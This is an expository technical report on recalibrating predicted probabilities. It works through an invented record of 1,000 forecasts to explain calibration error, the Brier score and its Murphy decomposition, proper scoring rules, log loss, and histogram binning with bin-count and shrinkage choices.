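# Recalibrating predicted probabilities: binning, online maps and the Brier score

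## What it means to recalibrate a probability

Recalibration means correcting stated probabilities by looking at how earlier ones turned out. A weather service, a doctor or a machine-learning classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) assigns probabilities to uncertain events, which can later be compared with what happened. If it rained on only 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, the obvious correction is to read the next 70% as 60%. Most of the subject concerns how to make that correction when there are few past forecasts, when the forecasts take thousands of different values, or when the relationship between forecasts and events changes over time.

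People have checked forecasts this way for at least a century. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table in the *Monthly Weather Review* that grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and gave the share of each group that was followed by rain. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints the table near the start. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, and most of the other forecasts were also slightly too low.

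### One record of 1,000 forecasts

An invented record will do for most of the arithmetic to come. A forecaster has made 1,000 forecasts and has used only three numbers.

| Forecast | Times used | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.20 too high |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.2 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.10 too low |

A *forecast* here is a stated probability for an event. The *outcome* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. In symbols, a forecaster has perfect calibration when

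P(outcome = 1 | forecast = p) = p

for every number p that the forecaster uses. The one in the table misses at all three.

A single forecast can't show whether probabilities are calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with a forecast of 0.7. The outcome is 0 or 1, so the error is 0.7 or 0.3, yet if the event happens in seven of ten such forecasts, they match the observed frequency exactly. The number of forecasts also matters. Suppose events forecast at 0.6 are independent and each has a 60% chance of happening. Five or fewer out of ten will still happen more than a third of the time, so five out of ten is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 300 forecasts, 150 or fewer events would happen less than once in a thousand such records. The errors in the table are much too large to be explained by chance.

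A *reliability diagram* shows the same thing graphically, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. The record gives two points below the diagonal, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), and one above it, (0.2, 0.3). Overconfidence usually looks like this, with high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. Real forecasters, and programs especially, rarely repeat a number exactly, so drawing the diagram requires first sorting the forecasts into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then plotting each bin's observed frequency against its mean forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against the older habit of plotting each point at the centre of its bin. This can shift a point by up to half the bin's width, enough to make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated or to hide real miscalibration.

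To summarize calibration in one number rather than a plot, people mostly use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average, over bins, of the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts.

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean forecast in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total number of forecasts. The ECE in our example is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.14, so a forecast is on average 14 percentage points away from the frequency of its group. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) credit the measure's popularity to Naeini and colleagues and to Guo and colleagues. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 forecasts go into one bin, the mean forecast is 0.60 and the frequency is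 0.52, so the ECE is only 0.08 because errors in opposite directions cancel.

### What a recalibration map may use

A *recalibration map* is a function that takes a stated probability and returns a corrected one. The natural map for the forecasting record sends 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3.

The map uses only the forecaster's stated probability. Two forecasts of 0.9 therefore get the same correction, even if one concerned an election that the forecaster had studied for months and the other a football match picked on a whim. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the corrected forecast as g(S), where S is the original one. Because g depends only on S, it can correct the probabilities but cannot recover information lost in producing S. Berta and colleagues note that a map of this kind works on any black-box model, since it needs only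 the model's outputs. For the same reason, it can also be used to correct a person's forecasts.

The map above is undefined at 0.75 because the record contains no forecast of that value. Every practical method needs a rule for such cases, and much of the difference between methods is in the rule they use.

The *calibration set*, used to fit the map, consists of past forecasts with known outcomes and is kept separate from the forecaster's training data. *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a model does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a map fitted to the training cases pushes forecasts closer to 0 and 1 than it should. For example, if a model has half-memorised its training cases, the events it puts at 0.9 might happen 98% of the time among those cases, and the map would raise 0.9 to 0.98.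 If such events happen 70% of the time in new cases, the map raises a forecast that was already too high.

Judging the map requires another set of data. The corrected forecasts 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have an ECE of exactly zero on the record only because the map was fitted to that record, and it will not fit the next 1,000 forecasts as exactly. Berta and colleagues therefore fit each map on one set of predictions and score it on another.

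So far the map is a *batch* map, fitted once to a calibration set and then left unchanged. An *online* map changes after every outcome. Suppose eight of the first ten events with a forecast of 0.9 happen. The simplest online map then changes the next 0.9 to 0.8. If that event doesn't happen, the following 0.9 becomes 8/11, or about 0.73. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the general arrangement as a sequence of rounds. In each round, an outside forecaster announces a probability, and a learner then issues its own forecast based on it.

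Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, take a forecaster whose 70% days turned out to be rainy 40% of the time. Changing every 70% to 40% in retrospect makes those forecasts perfectly calibrated, but the 40% is known only at the end, and the figure may have been different a month earlier. An online map must correct each day's forecast using only past days. A batch map avoids an online map's inaccurate early corrections but assumes that the future will resemble the calibration set. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, drop that assumption and keep updating the map's parameters as outcomes arrive.

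### The Brier score

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones. For example, someone who had answered 0.52 to all 1,000 questions in the record would have been perfectly calibrated on it. Comparing forecasters or maps therefore requires a loss that also rewards telling events apart.

The Brier score, the standard choice for scoring predicted probabilities, goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried that forecasters were paying more attention to the scoring system than to the weather and hedging their forecasts to suit it. He wanted a score that would not encourage this. The paper also gives early advice on recalibration. In a table of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed only half of those at 0.80 or above, and Brier concluded that the forecaster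 should adjust his scale.

For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and outcome y, the *Brier score* (or quadratic loss) is (p − y)², averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. In the record, each of the 280 hits at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each of the 120 misses adds 0.81, which makes 100 in all. The forecasts of 0.6 add 78 and the forecasts of 0.2 add 66, so the average is 244/1,000 = 0.244. The forecaster clearly knows something about the events, but this score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that forecasting 0.5 every time would give, whatever the outcomes.

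With several possible outcomes, the squares are summed over them:

Σ (p_k − y_k)²

where y_k is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. A forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three candidates costs 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the first one wins. This is Brier's own definition, and it runs from 0 to 2.

For a yes-or-no event, the full sum counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it is exactly double the single square. The record scores 0.244 with the single square and 0.488 with the full sum. Both conventions are in use, which makes published scores harder to compare. The documentation of scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* includes an example in which four forecasts score 0.0375 or 0.075 depending on one setting. By default, the function halves the score for two outcomes but not for three or more. Lane gives another variant that divides by the number of outcomes,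 which matches the halved version only when there are two. The rest of this report uses the single square for yes-or-no events and the full sum for events with three or more outcomes.

Brier's aim of not tempting the forecaster comes down to a short piece of algebra. Let the true probability of the event be q and the stated one p. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

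The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so stating the true probability is the unique best policy. If q is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9. The same argument works for several outcomes because it applies to each square in the sum.

A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if stating the true probability minimizes its expected value, and it is strictly proper if no other stated probability does equally well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the general idea at least to Good in 1952, though Brier already had the quadratic case.

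The absolute error |p − y| is a simple loss that lacks the property. When q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1. A forecaster scored by absolute error should therefore predict the event with certainty, even though it fails to happen three times in ten.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it reflects both how well a model is calibrated and how well it tells events apart. According to scikit-learn's guide, a model can have a lower score than another despite being worse calibrated, because it is much better at telling events apart. Separating the two qualities takes a further step.

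### Log-odds and logarithmic loss

Many maps work on a different scale from the probability itself. The *log-odds*, or logit, of p is

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The log-odds of a probability p is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above and negative below, and has no upper or lower limit. The *sigmoid* function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a log-odds value z back into a probability. One can therefore add to log-odds or multiply them, and the sigmoid still returns a probability between 0 and 1. The scale is also well suited to correcting overconfidence. The three forecasts in the record have log-odds of about 2.20, 0.41 and −1.39. Halving them and applying the sigmoid gives 0.75, 0.55 and 0.33, each within about five points of the observed frequency, so a single multiplication largely replaces three separate corrections.

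The *logarithmic loss* (log loss, also known as cross-entropy) is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, and Gupta and Ramdas use it to fit their maps. It penalizes confident misses more harshly than the Brier score does. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3 and a forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. The loss is infinite if a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, whereas the squared error of a single forecast can never exceed 1. Lane gives an argument for this severity, that a good system should not rule out possible events, and one against it, that one mislabelled case in the data can swamp the average. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*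 (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. The forecaster's average log loss on the record is 0.712, and the 120 misses at 0.9 account for well over a third of it. Forecasting 0.5 every time gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. So the forecaster narrowly beats the constant forecast by the Brier score but loses to it by log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreements as unavoidable because proper scoring rules all rank the true probabilities first but rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Here, the forecaster's high log loss comes from the stated probabilities. Replacing them with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 lowers the log loss on the same record to 0.636, well below that of the constant forecast.

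## How the Brier score separates wrong numbers from missing information

Replacing the forecasts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 also lowers the Brier score on the record, from 0.244 to 0.222. The difference of 0.022 came from stating the wrong numbers. The remaining 0.222 arises because events with the same forecast turned out differently, and giving them all the same new number cannot change that. A short derivation gives both amounts for any record.

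### The two terms

Put all forecasts of the same value in one bin. Take a bin with forecast p, in which a fraction f of the events happened. Each forecast has an error y − p, and the Brier score averages the squares of these errors. For any list of numbers,

mean of the squares = variance + square of the mean.

The errors in the bin have mean f − p. Subtracting the same p from every outcome does not change how much the outcomes vary, so the errors have the same variance as the outcomes, which for a list of zeros and ones is f(1 − f). Therefore

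mean squared error in the bin = (f − p)² + f(1 − f).

Weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts gives the whole score:

Brier score = Σ (n_b / N)(f_b − p_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) f_b(1 − f_b).

The first sum is the *calibration term* and the second is the *refinement term*. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Share of forecasts | Observed frequency f | Mean squared error | (f − p)² | f(1 − f) |
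|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.244 | 0.022 | 0.222 |

Miscalibration accounts for only 9% of this forecaster's Brier score, although the stated probabilities are off by 14 percentage points on average. The miscalibration term squares each gap, so moderate gaps add little to the score. The 0.9 bin, which has the largest gap, contributes 0.016 of the term's 0.022.

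Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. The Brier score's calibration term measures how accurate the labels are, and its refinement term measures how well the days are sorted. According to Yates's *External Correspondence* (1982), the meteorologist Sanders (1963) was apparently the first to split the score this way.

### The constant forecast and the three-part form

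The perfectly calibrated forecaster who always answers 0.52 has a calibration term of zero but a refinement term of 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496, and so does worse than the one who was wrong at all three numbers. Any constant forecast c scores 0.2496 + (c − 0.52)² on this record. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency useless to anyone who already knows it. Knowing it can take some expertise, though. For defaults on personal loans, Yates's example, a banker's constant forecast would probably be much closer to the overall frequency than a layperson's.

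Foster and Hart give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, has a calibration term of 1/16 and a refinement term of zero. These forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0% would remove all of the error.

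The constant forecast also serves as a benchmark. The variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance inside the bins plus the variance of the bin frequencies around the overall frequency. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses this identity, the law of total variance, to split the refinement term. With f̄ for the overall frequency,

refinement term = f̄(1 − f̄) − Σ (n_b / N)(f_b − f̄)².

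On the record the last sum is 0.4 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.22² = 0.0276. The 0.6 bin adds almost nothing to it, because its events happened about as often as events in general. Substituting gives the form that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
0.244 = 0.022 − 0.0276 + 0.2496.

*Reliability* is another name for the calibration term, so a forecaster wants it low. *Resolution* measures how far the bins separate likelier events from less likely ones, so a forecaster wants it high. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events. A forecaster therefore beats the constant forecast when resolution exceeds reliability. Here resolution is higher by only 0.0056.

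The names are confusing. Sanders called the refinement term "resolution", and *An intuitive rearranging* calls it "sharpness", although lower values are better. Waghmare and Ziegel use "miscalibration", "discrimination" and "uncertainty", which correctly suggest whether high or low values are better.

Separating out uncertainty matters when forecasters have faced different events. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first diagnostician's cases and 45% of the second's, so uncertainty is 0.09 for the first and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate by 0.04, and the second did better by 0.0175.

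The overall frequency can be too easy a benchmark. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* examines 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts, using a score related to the Brier score but suited to continuous quantities. The temperatures had a clear trend, and replacing the constant benchmark with one based on the previous summer cut the measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin.

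### Why no map can lower the refinement term

A recalibration map g uses only the stated probability, so it gives every forecast in a bin the same new probability and cannot separate the forecasts within that bin.

If g is one-to-one, it sends different forecasts to different numbers, so each bin keeps the same events and only its label changes. The refinement term does not depend on the labels, so it stays the same.

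If g sends two forecasts to the same number, their bins merge. Let the bins hold n₁ and n₂ forecasts and have frequencies f₁ and f₂. By the law of total variance, the merger raises the refinement term by

[n₁n₂ / (N(n₁ + n₂))] × (f₁ − f₂)².

This increase in the refinement term is zero if the two bins' frequencies are equal and positive otherwise. Any larger merger is a sequence of two-bin mergers, so no map lowers the refinement term.

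If a bin gets the new label q, its mean squared error is (f − q)² + f(1 − f), which is smallest at q = f. The lowest Brier score any map can reach on a record is therefore the record's refinement term, 0.222 for our forecaster, and recalibration can lower the score by at most the calibration term, 0.022. Calibeating, an online method, aims for the same reduction without knowing the final frequencies.

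A map that merges two predictions can still improve the Brier score. Suppose it sends both 0.9 and 0.6 to their joint frequency of 0.614, and 0.2 to 0.3. Merging adds about 0.007 to the refinement term, but the map removes the whole calibration term, so the score falls from 0.244 to 0.229.

Randomizing the replacement doesn't improve the expected score either. DeGroot and Fienberg consider someone who sees only another person's forecasts and replaces each one with a random draw, whose probabilities may depend on the original forecast. The expected score is then an average of the expected scores for the possible replacements, so it can't be better than the expected score for the best replacement. They present their result as a reason to recalibrate forecasters, an idea they credit to Lindley, Tversky and Brown.

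Lowering the refinement term requires information beyond the stated probability. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can put days that follow a single wet day in one bin and days that follow two wet days in another. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, each bin has a variance of only 0.09. A second forecaster may also supply the missing information. Sanders found that the average judgment of two or more forecasters with comparable experience was more skilful than the best individual's.

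But averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce forecasts that are not calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg imagine averaging a forecaster who is always right with one who always gives the overall frequency. With the record's frequency of 0.52, the average is 0.76 for every event that happens and 0.26 for every event that does not. These forecasts perfectly separate the events that happen from those that do not, but both numbers are wrong, so a recalibration map could remove the entire loss.

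The calculation so far treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, but chance alone makes the calibration term positive. If our forecaster had stated the true probabilities, and these were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected calibration term for independent events would be (0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21)/1,000, or about 0.0007. The 0.022 is far above that, but the gap can be much smaller with fewer forecasts or more bins. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate sampling variances for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

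### Other scoring rules

The split does not depend on squares. DeGroot and Fienberg proved a version for every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part form to any finite number of outcomes, for every strictly proper rule. (Bröcker learned of the earlier result only while preparing the paper, and remarks that atmospheric scientists seemed not to know it.)

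The *entropy* of q is the expected loss from stating q when q is the true probability. The *divergence* is the extra expected loss from stating p instead. For the Brier score, these are q(1 − q) and (p − q)², the two terms in the proof that the score is proper. If we replace q with the observed frequency in each bin, the average divergence is the calibration term and the average entropy is the refinement term.

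Applying this to log loss explains why the forecaster beat a constant forecast by one score and lost by the other. The log loss on the record splits as

0.712 = 0.076 − 0.057 + 0.692.

The wrong numbers add 0.076 to the log loss, more than the 0.057 that the sorting removes, but they add 0.022 to the Brier score, less than the 0.0276 that the sorting removes.

Bröcker shows that the limit on maps also holds under every strictly proper rule, so a forecast computed from another forecast cannot have higher resolution than the original. When neither of two forecasts contains the other's information, Bröcker expects their ranking to depend on the rule. Foster and Hart (2026) confirm this in *Proper Calibeating* with two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that compare differently under the quadratic rule and another proper rule. They also prove that as the quadratic calibration term shrinks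 to zero, so does the calibration term of every bounded proper rule, which makes good calibration less sensitive to the choice of rule. This guarantee does not cover log loss, which is unbounded.

### Bins that hold unequal forecasts

The derivation subtracted one p from every outcome in a bin. Reliability diagrams usually group nearby forecasts instead, and then the calibration and refinement terms need not add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out the difference. When the forecasts inside a bin vary, the variance of the errors includes their variance and their covariance with the outcomes:

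mean squared error in the bin = (mean forecast − f)² + f(1 − f) + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes.

Both extra terms are zero if all the forecasts in the bin are equal. Suppose instead that the 400 forecasts of 0.9 had really been 200 of 0.85, with 120 hits, and 200 of 0.95, with 160 hits. The mean forecast is still 0.9 and the frequency is still 0.7, so the usual two terms still give 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. The variance of the forecasts adds 0.0025, and the covariance term subtracts 0.01 because the higher forecasts went to likelier events, so the true score is 0.2425.

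The discrepancy can be large in real data. Stephenson and colleagues analyzed 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, which had a Brier score of 0.19. With only a few bins, the sum of the usual three components exceeded that score by up to 25%.

Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, arguing that one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. Siegert adds them to reliability instead, so that reliability equals the Brier score before recalibration minus the score after it. Siegert's choice is more useful for judging a particular map because it gives the actual improvement. In the example, replacing all 400 forecasts with 0.7 lowers the bin's score from 0.2425 to 0.21, a gain of 0.0325 rather than the 0.04 given by the usual calibration term. A map that treats 0.85 and 0.95 separately, sending them to 0.6 and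 0.8, gains 0.0425.

Giving every distinct forecast its own bin would make the split exact, but if all 1,000 forecasts were different, each bin would hold a single event and have no variance. The refinement term would be zero, as Foster and Hart point out, and the entire Brier score would count as miscalibration. The map that removed this miscalibration would send each past forecast to 0 or 1, depending on whether the event happened, and would be useless for the next forecast.

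## Histogram binning: replacing a forecast by the frequency in its bin

Histogram binning groups forecasts into bins and replaces each new forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. It uses an intermediate number of bins, often ten or so, because a single bin would turn every forecast into the overall frequency and a separate bin for each forecast would only reproduce past outcomes. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) introduced the method as a way to correct classifier scores.

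### The algorithm

The method needs n past forecasts with known outcomes.

1. Choose the number of bins, B.
2. Set the edges. Equal-width bins cut the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals of length 1/B. For equal-count bins, sort the forecasts and cut the sorted list into B groups of the same size.
3. In each bin, divide the number of events that happened by the number of forecasts.
4. For a new forecast, find its bin and return that fraction.

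Histogram binning uses the forecasts only to sort events into bins. If 70% of the events in a bin happened, the map returns 0.7 whether the forecasts in that bin averaged 0.8 or 0.3. It therefore also works on scores that weren't meant as probabilities.

Setting the edges of equal-width bins requires no data, but forecasts often fall mostly in a few bins. If 900 of 1,000 forecasts of rare events are below 0.1, ten equal-width bins put those 900 in the lowest bin and leave an average of about 11 for each of the others. A frequency near one half estimated from 11 outcomes has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Ten equal-count bins hold 100 forecasts each, but the top one stretches from 0.1 to 1, so forecasts of 0.15 and 0.95 get the same correction. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, chose equal-count bins for medical images,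 where a program gives each pixel a probability of belonging to some region. Overconfident programs put most pixels close to 0 or 1, which would leave the middle equal-width bins nearly empty.

Zadrozny and Elkan tried binning on naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent. It therefore counts related evidence more than once, which pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, although the scores usually rank the cases well. In their main test, the classifier predicted which past donors to a charity would give again, as about 5% did. They fitted ten equal-count bins on 95,412 people and tested them on another 96,367. Binning lowered the Brier score from 0.0506 to 0.0476 (their figures are halved here to match the single-square version). A constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.0480, which is better than the raw scores and slightly worse than the binned ones.

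These small differences had a large effect on the charity's calculated profit. A letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write only to people whose probability of giving, times the expected gift, exceeds that. Zadrozny and Elkan calculated a profit of $9,531 with the raw scores, $14,642 with the binned scores and $10,560 from writing to everyone. They considered a separate calibration set unnecessary for naive Bayes, though they recommend one for most other classifiers.

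### How many bins

With more bins, the map can follow the true frequencies more closely, but each bin has fewer outcomes from which to estimate its frequency. Wide bins and small samples per bin both raise the Brier score, and a short calculation shows how many bins balance the two effects.

Suppose the n calibration forecasts fall equally into B bins. In a bin where events happen with true frequency π, each outcome has variance π(1 − π), so the average of n/B independent outcomes has variance π(1 − π) × B/n. That is the expected squared gap between the number the map returns and the true frequency. In other words, it is a calibration term that the map itself creates. Averaged over the bins,

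estimation noise = B·v/n,

where v is the average outcome variance within bins.

The other cost is lost detail. All forecasts in a bin get the same number even if their events have different probabilities, and this raises the refinement term by the variance of those probabilities inside the bin. If the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast, a bin half as wide has about half the spread and a quarter of the variance. So

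lost detail ≈ c/B²,

where c is larger when the true probability varies more from one end of the scale to the other.

For forecasts that are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and already calibrated, both constants are easy to find. The average of p(1 − p) over that range is 1/2 − 1/3, so v is 1/6, ignoring a small addition from the spread inside bins. Numbers spread evenly over an interval of width w have variance w²/12, and each bin has width 1/B, so c is 1/12. The total cost is

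B/(6n) + 1/(12B²).

Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives 1/(6n) = 1/(6B³), so B = n^(1/3). With 1,000 calibration forecasts, the best number of bins is 10.

| Bins | Outcomes per bin | Estimation noise | Lost detail | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0208 | 0.0212 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |
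| 50 | 20 | 0.0083 | 0.0000 | 0.0084 |

The exact number of bins matters little, since anything from 7 to 14 adds less than 0.003 to the Brier score. With eight times as much data, the best number of bins doubles and the increase in the score falls to a quarter of its size.

These forecasts needed no correction, so binning only worsened their Brier score, by 0.0025. Binning improves the score only when it removes a calibration term larger than the error it adds. As a rough guide, with 1,000 calibration forecasts, the stated probabilities must be off by more than about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.0025) for binning to help. With 125, they must be off by more than about 10 points. The forecaster who said 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 had a calibration term of 0.022, which corresponds to about 15 points and is well above both thresholds.

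Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, proved that equal-count binning achieves the same rates much more generally. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the noise grows as B/n and their bound on the lost detail shrinks as 1/B², so the best B is again of order n^(1/3), and the sum of the two bounds then falls as n^(−2/3). They assume that forecasts do not repeat, that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, and that between any two forecasts it rises by at most K times the share of forecasts lying between them. Without the last assumption, their bound on the lost detail is only 2/B.

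The theorem's constants are too loose for choosing the number of bins. For evenly spread, calibrated forecasts, K is 1 and the bound on lost detail is 8/B², which is 96 times the true value. But the predicted rates were more accurate in simulations by Sun and colleagues, where the noise grew as B^0.93 and the lost detail shrank as B^(−1.75), close to the predicted powers of 1 and −2.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, had already suggested about n^(1/3) bins, a figure from the theory of histogram classifiers. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) gives the same order as the best choice for estimating how miscalibrated a model is.

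Testing whether forecasts are calibrated calls for a different rule for the number of bins, because a test can pool weak evidence from many bins without estimating any one frequency well. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives a maximum number of bins that grows as n². By its formula, a test to detect an ECE of 0.2, with false-alarm and miss probabilities adding up to 10%, can use up to 73 bins with 1,000 forecasts and 295 with 2,000. A map with 295 bins fitted to 2,000 forecasts would be very noisy, because each bin would have only about seven outcomes.

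### Shrinkage in small bins

If nine of ten events in a bin happened, the raw frequency is 0.90, but ten outcomes are weak evidence that the true probability is that high. The problem is worse when all ten happen, because the map then returns a forecast of exactly 1, and the log loss becomes infinite if a later event with that forecast doesn't happen. Even if each event has only a 95% chance of happening, all ten will happen about 60% of the time.

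The usual remedy is to add imaginary outcomes, or pseudo-counts, to each bin. Laplace's correction adds one event that happened and one that did not, so k events out of N become (k + 1)/(N + 2), and nine out of ten becomes 10/12, or 0.83. This pulls every bin towards one half, which Zadrozny and Elkan consider unreasonable when the event is rare. They prefer to pull towards the base rate b, with a strength of m pseudo-counts:

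(k + m·b)/(N + m).

One can also pull the bin's frequency towards the original forecast p by replacing b with p. The table uses the record's base rate of 0.52, an original forecast of 0.7 and m = 10.

| Rule | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One pseudo-count each way | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pull towards the base rate | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Pull towards the original forecast | 0.80 | 0.88 |

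For recalibration, it is usually better to shrink the bin frequency toward the original forecast than toward the base rate, which uses none of the forecaster's information. If the forecast is off by d and the outcome variance in the bin is s, the expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is given a weight of m = s/d² pseudo-counts. For a forecast of 0.7, s is 0.21. A typical error of 10 percentage points then gives m = 21, and an observed frequency of nine out of ten becomes 0.76. If the typical error is 20 points, m is only about 5 and the result is 0.83.

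Zadrozny and Elkan shrank frequencies toward the base rate much more strongly for decision trees, which split the training cases into ever smaller groups, called leaves. They set m = 200 for the charity data, where the base rate was 5%, so a leaf with nine donors among ten people would get an estimate of 0.09. Strong shrinkage is reasonable here because the tree-growing program searches for groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one gave, and extreme frequencies in small leaves often result from that search. Histogram binning does not search for extreme groups in this way, so its bins need less shrinkage.

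### A guarantee for every bin

The n^(1/3) rule minimizes an average error, which can be small even when the probability assigned to one bin is badly wrong. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) bounds the error in all the bins at once.

Equal-count binning uses the same data to place the edges and to compute the frequencies, but the standard inequalities require independent outcomes. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, avoided this problem by splitting the calibration set and using one part for each task. The later paper shows that the split is unnecessary. Suppose we sort 101 forecasts and cut the list at the median, the 51st. Once we know the median, the 50 forecasts below it (in no particular order) behave exactly like 50 new, independent draws from that part of the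 range. The median itself is not such a draw, so the algorithm leaves its outcome out of the averages. With B bins, this discards only B − 1 outcomes.

The rest of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of N independent yes-or-no outcomes misses the true frequency by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep the chance of a failure in any bin below α, allow each bin a chance of α/B. Each bin has at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 usable outcomes, where the brackets mean rounding down, and solving for ε gives

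ε = √[ ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ].

Zadrozny and Elkan's original version keeps the outcomes on the bin edges, which adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the error bound. With 2,900 calibration forecasts, ten bins and α = 0.1, the total bound is just under 0.1, so with at least 90% probability, all ten recalibrated forecasts are within 10 percentage points of the true frequencies.

The theorem holds however frequencies depend on forecasts, provided that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, there are at least two calibration forecasts per bin, and no two forecasts are equal (random tie-breaking can handle repeats). Its guarantee does not cover refinement. Gupta and Ramdas point out that with a single bin, 150 forecasts are enough to give an error below 0.1 with 90% confidence, but that the map is then a constant.

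In theory, avoiding the split greatly reduces the data needed. For a weaker guarantee, which averages over new cases instead of covering every bin, the split version with ten bins needs about 17,500 calibration forecasts and the unsplit version 1,500. In experiments on credit-card default records, 1,000 were enough with the split and 500 without it. Equal-width bins also did well on average in these experiments but failed the test that covers every bin, because some bins held few forecasts.

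Gupta and Ramdas suggest choosing the number of bins, B, by weighing the guaranteed bound on error against the detail lost. Their examples use fewer bins than the n^(1/3) rule because they aim to limit the error in even the worst bin.

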